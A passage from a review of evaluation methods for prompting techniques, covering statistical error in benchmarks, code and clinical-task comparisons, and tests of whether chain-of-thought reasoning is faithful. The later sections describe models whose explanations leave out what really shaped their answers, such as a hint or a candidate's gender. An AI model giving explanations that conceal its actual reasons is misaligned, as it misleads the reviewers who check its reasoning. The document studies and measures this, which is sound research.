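Even a carefully scored comparison can mislead if it has too few questions. Mirzaei measured the uncertainty of paired differences with 150 questions and estimated it for 100. The last row of this table extrapolates to the full GSM8K test set, using the rule that standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

| Questions | Standard error of a paired difference, in points | 95 percent interval |
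|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 to 3.9 | about ±3 to ±8 |
| 150 | 1.3 to 3.2 | about ±3 to ±6 |
| 1,319 | 0.4 to 1.1 | about ±1 to ±2 |

Many of the differences between prompting techniques are smaller than 3 points, so tests with 100 questions will usually miss them. Based on Mirzaei's median standard error of 2.6 points on 150 questions, a test needs about 2,000 questions to detect a true difference of 2 points four times out of five. The GSM8K test set has fewer questions than that.

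Asking each question many times does not solve this problem. Let n be the number of questions and K the number of replies to each. The standard error of a model's accuracy is then

standard error = √( V / n + W / (nK) )

V measures how much the model's chance of a right answer varies from question to question, and W measures how much its replies to the same question vary. Extra replies to each question shrink only the part that contains W.

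Suppose a model averages 70 percent on 100 questions. If it has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly, the variance between questions (V) is 0 and the average variance within a question (W) is 0.21. The standard error is 4.6 points with one reply per question and 0.9 points with 25. If the model is instead always right on 70 questions and always wrong on the other 30, V is 0.21 and W is 0, so the standard error stays at 4.6 points however often the researcher repeats the questions.

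Treating the 2,500 replies as 2,500 separate questions gives 0.9 in both cases, which is five times too small in the second. A clustered standard error corrects this by treating related replies as a group. *evalci*, a 2026 paper about statistical software for evaluations, credits Evan Miller with showing that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those researchers typically report. A later paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. If so, a published interval of ±5 points should be between ±8 and ±13.

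Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that researchers publish a standard error with every score and, when they compare models, also publish the paired differences and their standard errors. The same advice applies to comparing prompts. Miller also recommends sampling several replies per question, but advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

### Many tests at once

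Researchers often compare many techniques on several models and test sets, and some of the differences will look real by chance. If none of seven techniques has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 30 percent. With 36 comparisons, it is 84 percent.

The Holm correction accounts for testing several techniques at once by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With seven tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6 and so on, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. In Mirzaei's experiment, one greedy chain of thought from the 3B model beat sampled chains on MATH-500 by 5.7 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 11.1. That difference would count as significant on its own, but after correction for the seven techniques tested in that setting, the p-value was 0.204.

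How widely to apply the correction is partly a matter of judgement. Of Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, 15 were significant without it, 10 with the narrower correction and 2 with the strictest. The strictest correction protects best against false alarms but misses more real differences. Mirzaei reports all three counts, so readers can choose which to use.

The first Wharton report found one significant effect of politeness, in which GPT-4o-mini did 6.6 points better with "Please" than with "I order" (p = 0.006). The report did not correct for its 36 comparisons between prompts, and this effect would not be significant after a Holm correction across all of them. GPT-4o, by contrast, did 4.0 points worse with "Please". The GPT-4o-mini effect was therefore probably due to chance.

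Published gains can also disappear when other researchers repeat the tests. Vaugrante and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, retested several techniques, including expert personas and a method that has the model rephrase the question first. On questions from five test sets that they had checked by hand, nearly all of the techniques made no significant difference. This is a reason to doubt the original gains, but a modest sample could miss a real gain of 2 or 3 points.

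### How often an answer has to be right

A researcher who asks a model the same question many times has to decide how many right answers count as success. If the model answers correctly in 60 of 100 attempts, it scores 0.6 under average accuracy, 1 under a rule that requires a majority of right answers, and 0 under a rule that requires at least 90.

Meincke and colleagues used three thresholds in their first report, requiring 100, 90 or 51 right answers out of 100. One test was whether telling the model how to format its response helps. The table shows the gain in percentage points. An asterisk marks p < 0.05 before any correction for multiple tests.

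| Right answers required | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | +8.6* | +12.1* |
| At least 90 | +5.6 | +10.1* |
| At least 51 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is consistently important, but their results support this only at the stricter thresholds. The formatting instruction made right answers more consistent without changing how many questions the models usually got right. It may have helped the models reason more steadily, or may just have made their answers easier for a program to find.

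They also report that neither model did significantly better than random guessing when all 100 answers had to be right. With the formatting instruction, GPT-4o was only 5.1 points above the 25 percent they assumed for guessing. That baseline makes the models look worse than they were, because someone who guesses anew each time on a four-option question has practically no chance of getting it right 100 times in a row, or even 51 times out of 100. The baseline at these thresholds should be close to zero, far below GPT-4o's score of about 30 percent.

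A standard called PASS@100 has the opposite problem. It counts a question as solved if any of 100 attempts is right, so a random guesser would solve practically every multiple-choice question.

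## Comparisons on programming and clinical tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with one short answer that a program can check against a key. Practical work is often messier, since code has to run inside a larger project and a patient's notes can be long, fragmented and full of abbreviations. Several studies have compared prompting techniques on such tasks, but none gave the techniques equal computing budgets.

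### Techniques that run the code

*Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 techniques, many of them developed for GPT-3.5, on GPT-4o and on o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The code generation test used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The baseline prompt contained only the problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed the problem's tests.

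Three of the techniques run the program and let the model repair it. In AgentCoder, one agent writes the program, another writes tests, and a third runs them and reports the results. Self-collaboration divides the work among an analyst, a coder and a tester. LDB runs the program in small blocks and shows the model the value of each variable along the way. The token counts for o1-mini include its hidden reasoning.

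| Technique | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | o1-mini accuracy | o1-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 90.4 | 369 | 93.9 | 1,556 |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.5 | 401 | 94.1 | 1,809 |
| AgentCoder | 96.3 | 615 | 95.1 | 2,909 |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9 | 733 | 95.7 | 2,749 |
| LDB | 94.5 | 703 | 96.3 | 4,450 |

AgentCoder's gain of 5.9 points on GPT-4o amounts to about ten problems. When the researchers kept its prompts but removed the test runs and repairs, accuracy fell to 87.8 percent, below the baseline. The other two techniques also scored close to the baseline without test runs and repairs. The gain therefore came from the test results, which gave the model new information. Word problems have no equivalent to running the code. AgentCoder still used 1.7 times as many tokens as the baseline, so a fairer comparison would be against a method that writes two programs and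 keeps the one that passes more of the model's own tests.

The gains on o1-mini were smaller, and part of them may come from formatting. Nearly 40 percent of its failures with the plain prompt occurred because the scoring tools could not process the answer's format. If the code in those answers was otherwise correct, fixing the format alone would raise the baseline from 93.9 to about 96.3 percent, level with LDB.

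Formatting mattered even more when the models translated programs from Python to Java. GPT-4o scored 0 percent with the plain prompt, largely because the scoring program expected a single function and the models tended to write a whole class. Adding one solved example raised its score to 77.6 percent. UniTrans, which has the model write tests and repair its translation, raised it to 81.7 percent. With o1-mini, UniTrans scored lower than the single example, 68.2 percent to 80.3, and took 175 seconds per program instead of 10.

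In the other direction, from Java to Python, a technique called LostinTransl did best on both models, scoring about 97 to 98 percent. But it used the test set's own tests to find mistakes, much as some earlier studies of self-correction used the correct answers to decide when to stop.

Wang, Sun and colleagues also had models summarise code in one sentence, and a GPT model rated the summaries from 1 to 5. Having GPT-4o criticise and rewrite its summary raised the rating from 4.14 to 4.42 for Java and from 3.71 to 4.46 for Python, but used nearly eight times as many output tokens. Giving it an expert persona worked as well for Java, with almost no extra output. The gains from self-criticism are some evidence that it helps with writing, but it lowered o1-mini's ratings by about 0.4 or 0.5.

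### Similar examples and similarity scores

*Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) covered more kinds of programming work. It compared 14 techniques against a simple instruction on ten tasks, with about 390 items per task. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model o3-mini. The items were divided among ten wordings of each technique.

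The table gives averages over the four models. "Similarity" means resemblance to a reference answer, and "similar examples" means solved examples chosen because they resemble the current item.

| Task | Measure | Simple instruction | Best technique | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find defects | Accuracy | 66.2 | Thread of thought | 73.7 |
| Spot duplicate code | F1 | 66.0 | Similar examples | 68.6 |
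| Predict the type of error | Accuracy | 78.2 | Similar examples | 82.5 |
| Match code to a question | Accuracy | 51.0 | Universal self-consistency | 55.7 |
| Translate code | Similarity | 30.2 | Similar examples | 42.1 |
| Fix bugs | Similarity | 36.3 | Self-generated examples | 36.0 |
| Plant a bug | Similarity | 68.0 | Similar examples | 69.9 |
| Write a test's check | Similarity | 25.2 | Similar examples | 65.4 |
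| Summarise code | Similarity | 4.2 | Self-generated examples | 4.2 |
| Write code | Similarity | 23.2 | Universal self-consistency | 24.4 |

Thread of thought has the model go through the code piece by piece, and universal self-consistency has it pick the most consistent of several replies. With 14 techniques compared, a lead of a point or two means little. The simple instruction scored above the average of the techniques both on tasks that involve understanding code and on tasks that involve writing it.

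The 40-point gain on writing a test's check is too large to be luck, but it probably exaggerates the improvement in the code. A programmer can check the same behaviour in many ways, but the score depends on how closely the check resembles the original line. Similar examples show the model which names and functions the original programmers preferred. The researchers also drew these examples from the full dataset, leaving out only the item itself, so some may have been near copies of it. A team with its own coding style would benefit from such examples, but the result doesn't show that the model became better at deciding what to test.

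The scoring may also have lowered the scores of techniques that produce long replies. If a reply lacked the requested markers around the answer, the program scored the whole reply, including any reasoning. Tree of thoughts scored 0.9 on writing the check in a test, which looks more like a scoring failure than bad code. Two of the paper's tables also list different techniques as the worst for nine of the ten tasks, so the low scores are weak evidence against any particular technique.

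On o3-mini, similar examples and a role prompt each did best on three tasks. Santana Junior and colleagues also measured efficiency by dividing each score by the tokens or seconds used. The simple instruction usually ranked first per token, as expected, since that measure favors short prompts. Similar examples made the prompt longer but often led to quick replies, while Self-Refine and universal self-consistency were among the slowest techniques.

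### Whether newer models gain less

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models on 195 Python functions from GitHub projects. Many of the functions depend on other code in the project. The researchers ran each prompt three times and counted how many functions passed their tests. The baseline prompt gave the task and asked for a function in one code block. The few-shot prompt added two examples. Contrastive chain-of-thought added examples with correct and deliberately scrambled explanations.

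The paper gives its changes as percentages of the baseline score. The table below converts its counts into percentage points.

| Model | Baseline | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.9 | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4 | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 36.9 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
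| Mistral Large | 40.7 | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models gain little from these techniques or even do worse with them, while Qwen models still benefit substantially from few-shot and contrastive prompts. The counts don't support this contrast. The older Qwen model did worse with both prompts, and the newer one gained less from each than GPT-4o did. The researchers based their conclusion partly on subtracting the older model's change from the newer one's, so most of Qwen's apparently large few-shot gain is the disappearance of the older model's loss.

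The fall in GPT's few-shot gain, from 4.3 to 1.2 points, is also hard to attribute to the newer model. Khojah and colleagues had earlier given GPT-4o the same few-shot prompts for the same 195 functions and measured a gain of 3.9 points. The gains from two runs of nominally the same model therefore differ by almost as much as the gains from the two generations.

Chain-of-thought did little for code in either this study or that of Wang, Sun and colleagues, except on Mistral 7B. Few-shot prompting helped five of the six models, but by at most 5 points, far less than the 40-point gain on test checks. Part of the reason is probably that a program either passes its tests or fails, however closely it resembles the reference. The contrastive prompt also contains solved examples, so the scrambled explanations may contribute little to its gains. The study did not measure cost.

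In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked whether a newer model with one prompt could replace whole systems. They took 35 techniques from the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering and had a language model write a single prompt for each task. They ran these prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, without tools or repair rounds. The single prompt beat the published result in 13 cases, lost in 13 and had mixed results in 9.

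Most of the original systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so the comparison isn't like for like. It can show that a system is no longer worth building, but not that its technique never worked. The single prompt did best at writing code, where it won six of nine cases. It usually lost when the original system supplied information the model could not infer. One such system analyses how data flows through blockchain programs to find payment approvals that someone could reuse. It had an F1 of 88, compared with 40 for the single prompt.

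In a fairer test from the same study, Salsabil and colleagues wrote a second version of each prompt that described the original technique's steps, and ran both versions on the same model. Adding the steps helped in 12 cases, hurt in 14 and had mixed effects in 9, while making the prompts 80 percent longer and the runs about 15 percent more expensive. Some of the steps called for tools that the model didn't have, so the results are weak evidence about the full systems. They do suggest that describing a good procedure adds little for a model of this strength. Which techniques suit which programming tasks is still an open question, which participants in a workshop described in *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) raised for future research.

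### Chain-of-thought on clinical records

In the largest study of clinical text, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included diagnosing a disease, extracting drugs or events from notes, and summarising. The researchers asked for only the final answer in the baseline prompt, and for a step-by-step analysis before the answer in the chain-of-thought prompt. Each model gave one reply at temperature 0.

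Chain-of-thought lowered the average score of 82 models, or 86 percent of those tested, typically by about 2 points. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. The largest gain was 2.2 points. Four other pairs of prompts, tested on four models, also produced losses, so the prompts' wording is unlikely to be the cause.

Wu and colleagues' claim that weaker models suffer larger losses is true only when losses are measured as a percentage of the baseline score. In points, the average loss in their full results is about 2.5 for each of the four stronger fifths of the models and a little under 2 for the weakest fifth.

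The researchers think scores fall because errors build up over a long chain and the reasoning drifts away from the patient's record. They sorted four models' replies by length and compared each group with direct answers to the same items. The loss grew with length. For GPT-4o, it rose from about 5 to 15 percent of the direct-answer score. Losses were smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the record. Chains that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and laboratory test abbreviations.

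They also used OpenAI's o3 to check the reasoning on three hospital-record tasks. It flagged unsupported or medically false claims in 7.7 percent of GPT-4o's chains and 25.4 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's. A clinical expert who reviewed a sample of 200 mostly agreed with o3's assessments. In some cases, a model treated an illness from the patient's past as a current one. Such errors could plausibly lead to wrong answers, but the results don't show that they caused the overall loss, because the records that lead to long or careless reasoning may differ in other ways.

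The study's results suggest that reasoning itself is not the problem. Wu and colleagues tested several Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning both off and on, and the table shows the five largest.

| Model | Off, direct answer | Off, chain-of-thought | On, direct answer | On, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
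| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Switching on built-in reasoning raised every direct-answer score by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Asking for a written analysis lowered nine of the ten scores, including all five with built-in reasoning on. The gains from built-in reasoning suggest that thinking at length did not in itself make these models misread clinical records. Perhaps training taught them to catch mistakes in their built-in reasoning but not in an analysis written on request.

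Formatting may be another cause of the loss. Many of the tasks require a list or label in an exact layout, which is easier to get wrong at the end of a long analysis. In their study of medical concepts, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid replies more than 90 percent of the time with chain-of-thought, which suggests that other models did not reach that threshold. Counting invalid replies separately from wrong answers would show how much of the loss comes from clinical errors.

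The baseline is a less likely explanation for the loss, because the unrequested reasoning that Ariel and colleagues found in baseline answers would make the measured loss smaller. The tasks probably do explain why there was no large gain, since gains in the wider literature are concentrated in mathematics and logic, and most work with clinical text involves little of either.

Wu and colleagues did not report costs, and they did not test solved examples or self-consistency. Solved examples could still help, especially on tasks that require an exact format.

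## Comparisons of how faithful the written reasoning is

Anyone who checks a model's work by reading its reasoning needs the answer to be correct and the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work with GPT-3.5. Researchers asked the model 100 times whether a man or a woman was better qualified for a nursing job, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again. The model mostly preferred the woman both times. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender, so a reader checking them for bias would have found no sign of it.

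### How the tests work

Nobody can directly observe why a model gave an answer, so researchers change the reasoning or the question and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first two tests below, and Turpin and colleagues introduced the third. On the pencil problem, a sound chain of thought reaches 60, then 34, then the answer, 58.

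1. Truncation. The researcher cuts the chain after the line that gives 60 and has the model answer immediately, then repeats this with the cut in other places. If the model already answers 58 at the first cut, it didn't need the later lines.
2. Added mistake. A language model rewrites one step so that it is wrong, for example by adding 2 pencils instead of 2 boxes. The model being tested continues from there and gives an answer. An answer of 36 suggests that it relied on the written steps, and 58 suggests that it didn't.
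3. Biasing hint. The researcher adds "I think the answer is 36" to the question. If this changes the model's answer and the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a real cause.

Lanham and colleagues also extended Wei and colleagues' rows-of-dots test, making the rows as long as the longest chain of reasoning for each question, and accuracy still did not rise.

### Chain-of-thought and decomposition

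In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used all three tests to compare prompting techniques. They ran a model closely related to Claude 1.3 on 300 questions from each of four test sets: HotpotQA (yes-or-no questions only), StrategyQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

The experiments used two forms of decomposition. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes all the sub-questions and their answers in one reply. In factored decomposition, the model answers each sub-question in a separate call that doesn't include the original question. For example, to work out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model answers when The Shins formed in one call and when Paramore formed in another. It then gets the original question and both dates in a final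 call. A hint in the original question can't affect the dates unless the model copies it into a sub-question.

| Measure | Few-shot direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, percent | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to truncation, score | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake, percent | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
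| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion, points | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition looks most faithful on all three tests, but its accuracy is 4.2 points lower than chain-of-thought's. The separate calls probably cause much of this loss, because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. Chain-of-thought decomposition kept nearly all the accuracy, but it was more affected by a wrong suggestion than ordinary chain-of-thought was. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank it as more faithful than ordinary chain-of-thought by averaging the tests, though they had no particular reason to weight them equally.

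The techniques differed little under a second kind of bias. When the correct option was A in every solved example, chain-of-thought lost 1.2 points and chain-of-thought decomposition lost 2.8, while factored decomposition gained 2.1, probably by chance.

Some details of the experiment favor decomposition. All the few-shot prompts used the same 14 example questions, but the researchers originally chose those questions for factored decomposition and added to them to fix failures they noticed. An added mistake may also do more damage in a decomposition, where it spoils a whole sub-question and its answer, than in a chain of thought, where it spoils about a sentence. Factored decomposition does better on the suggestion test because most of its calls don't include the suggestion. This makes the answer less biased, but it doesn't make the model more likely to mention a bias that remains.

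### Self-consistency

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, January 2026) tested whether self-consistency changes faithfulness as well as accuracy. Mehta gave four models 100 GSM8K problems and sampled 1, 5 or 20 chains per problem at temperature 0.7. Each model also had to answer every problem with only a number, and a chain counted as faithful if its answer differed from that direct answer. This test is the extreme case of truncation, in which all the reasoning is removed.

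| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0, 90.0, 86.0 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0, 74.3, 74.3 | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0, 99.0, 98.0 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0, 86.0, 83.0 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Accuracy and faithfulness diverged most clearly for Claude, whose accuracy fell 3.7 points while its faithfulness score more than tripled. Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks when producing several chains and reconsiders correct answers.

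That explanation can't be correct, because the model generates each chain without access to the others. The faithfulness test also scores each chain separately, before any vote, so the average score should be the same for 1, 5 and 20 chains, apart from chance. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 is far too large to be due to chance, so something else must have changed between the runs.

Other figures suggest a problem with the data. An accuracy of 74.3 percent is impossible with 100 problems, so some replies were probably missing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 78 percent with one chain, while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 91 percent on GSM8K in Pushkin and colleagues' experiment. The scoring program may often have failed to find the right number in a reply. This would also raise the faithfulness score, since a misread answer usually differs from the direct one.

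GPT-5.2's 12-point gain from five chains is the study's only significant change in accuracy (p = 0.031), and it would not be significant after correcting for the eight comparisons. The study is therefore weak evidence about how self-consistency affects accuracy or faithfulness. Voting changes which answer the user gets, but there is no obvious reason it would change how faithful each chain is.

### Unfaithful reasoning or an easy question

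A deeper problem with this test is that, for a model that is nearly always right with chain-of-thought, the faithfulness score is almost the same as the accuracy gain from chain-of-thought. DeepSeek's single chains were right on 98 of 100 problems and differed from its direct answers on 44. It must therefore have got between 42 and 46 problems wrong when it answered directly, so chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 40 to 44 points.

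Lanham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The last two columns show the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where they cut the chain of reasoning or added a mistake.

| Test set | Direct accuracy | Chain-of-thought accuracy | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
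| AQuA | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 11 | 20 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | 12 | 23 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 7 | 15 |
| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | 5 | 11 |
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

The better the model did without reasoning, the less its answers depended on the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also found that reasoning first changed the answers to addition problems less often when the problems were easier or the model was larger. They acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. A model that already knows what 3 times 4 is will answer 12 whether or not it has written "3 × 4 = 12", but that line may still describe how it got the answer.

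Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* that the test largely measures ability. A weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks unfaithful when it is only guessing. To correct for this, they divided the share of answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning by the share that kept the same letter when the options were shuffled. The corrected measure of unfaithfulness closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74), while the original hardly did (R² = 0.03).

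Part of that link comes from the correction itself. When four options are shuffled, a model that always knows the answer picks the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its score can reach 4, while a model that always picks A without reasoning can't score above 1. The corrected score therefore rises with ability even if faithfulness doesn't. The table above is better evidence for their argument because it is uncorrected.

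If a model changes its answer when a mistake is added to its written reasoning, that doesn't prove the original reasoning was faithful. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, the correct answer was 7.2 percent, but an added mistake led the model to 6 percent. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67 percent. The model clearly relied on the altered reasoning, but the original reasoning may still have left out something that influenced the original answer.

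Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked the tests on models whose reasons for an answer they had set. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France and told another copy that it is London. Both should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only for the first. The tests, including truncation and added mistakes, often did no better than chance at telling which explanation was faithful. The researchers constructed most of the explanations, so the tests may work better on a model's own reasoning.

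### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long draft before its answer. The draft's conclusion may not depend on its earlier steps, and the final answer may not depend on the draft. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes these two failures of faithfulness.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 items by placing flawed reasoning at the start of the model's draft and letting it continue. An output counted as faithful only if the model changed its conclusion in response to the flawed reasoning and explained any switch in position along the way. Half of the outputs failed. The pass rate ranged from 26 percent for Magistral Small to 73 percent for Qwen3 32B, and from 24 percent on programming to 70 percent on legal questions.

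Under this definition, a model fails if it openly points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, even though a user would want it to do that. Han and colleagues report that models failed more often through inconsistency, such as dropping the flawed argument without comment, than through a lack of any change. Scores may be low in programming and mathematics partly because errors there are easier to notice.

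Tests using hints have produced mixed results. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without built-in reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. Both can be true if reasoning models disclose hints more often than other models do but still usually leave them out.

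Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 recent models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. On GSM8K, this changed DeepSeek-V3.2's answer less than 4 percent of the time. But chain-of-thought raised the model's accuracy by 55 points, so the reasoning as a whole clearly mattered. This test can make useful reasoning look unnecessary because a missing sentence is often easy to reconstruct from the ones around it.

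The paper ranks OpenAI's o4-mini as the most faithful model, but that result is doubtful. When given one sentence of its reasoning about whether a film review was positive or negative, o4-mini repeated its original verdict only 1.6 percent of the time, while random guessing would match it about half the time. The scoring program probably failed to get a usable answer from most of these replies and counted them as changed.

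Some of this work also compares prompts. When Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the share of necessary steps rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent. A prompt to break down the evidence piece by piece raised that share from 11.9 to 20.6 percent, but accuracy fell from 95 to 76 percent. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), stronger instructions to rely on the written reasoning raised one model's faithfulness score on a fact-checking test from 0.46 to 0.62. Another model's score rose from 0.14 to 0.33, then fell to 0.13 as the instructions became even stronger.

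Luo and colleagues told two open models to ignore any opinion in the question. The factors cited in the explanations then seemed to match those that influenced the answers more closely. For Qwen3.5 9B, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.48, though the intervals overlap. But when a hint still changed that model's answer, the explanation mentioned the hint only 2 percent of the time, down from 23 percent. The same prompt therefore seemed to help by one reasonable measure of faithfulness but not by another.

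The paper's own method raised the correlation to 0.87. A second model deletes everything from the question that the first explanation didn't name as an influence, and the original model then answers the shortened question. Like factored decomposition, this works by hiding information from the model instead of getting the model to report what influenced it.

### Choosing a technique by faithfulness

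Easy questions distort comparisons between models or test sets much more than comparisons between techniques. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same model and questions throughout. Adding a mistake to the reasoning changed 9.6 percent of answers with chain-of-thought and 33.6 percent with factored decomposition, and easy questions alone can't explain that difference. Ranking techniques with such an experiment therefore gives some information about which written reasoning the model actually uses.

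Accuracy doesn't show how faithful a model's written reasoning is. Han and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy and faithfulness (r = 0.09) once they accounted for differences between models and tasks. Faithful reasoning can also be incorrect, since a model can follow the bad argument it wrote to a wrong answer.

Faithful reasoning may make wrong answers easier for a reviewer to catch. Factored decomposition produced about 18 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 14 for chain-of-thought. To make up the difference, a reviewer would have to catch at least four more mistakes per 100 questions by reading the sub-questions than by reading a chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test whether people can do that.
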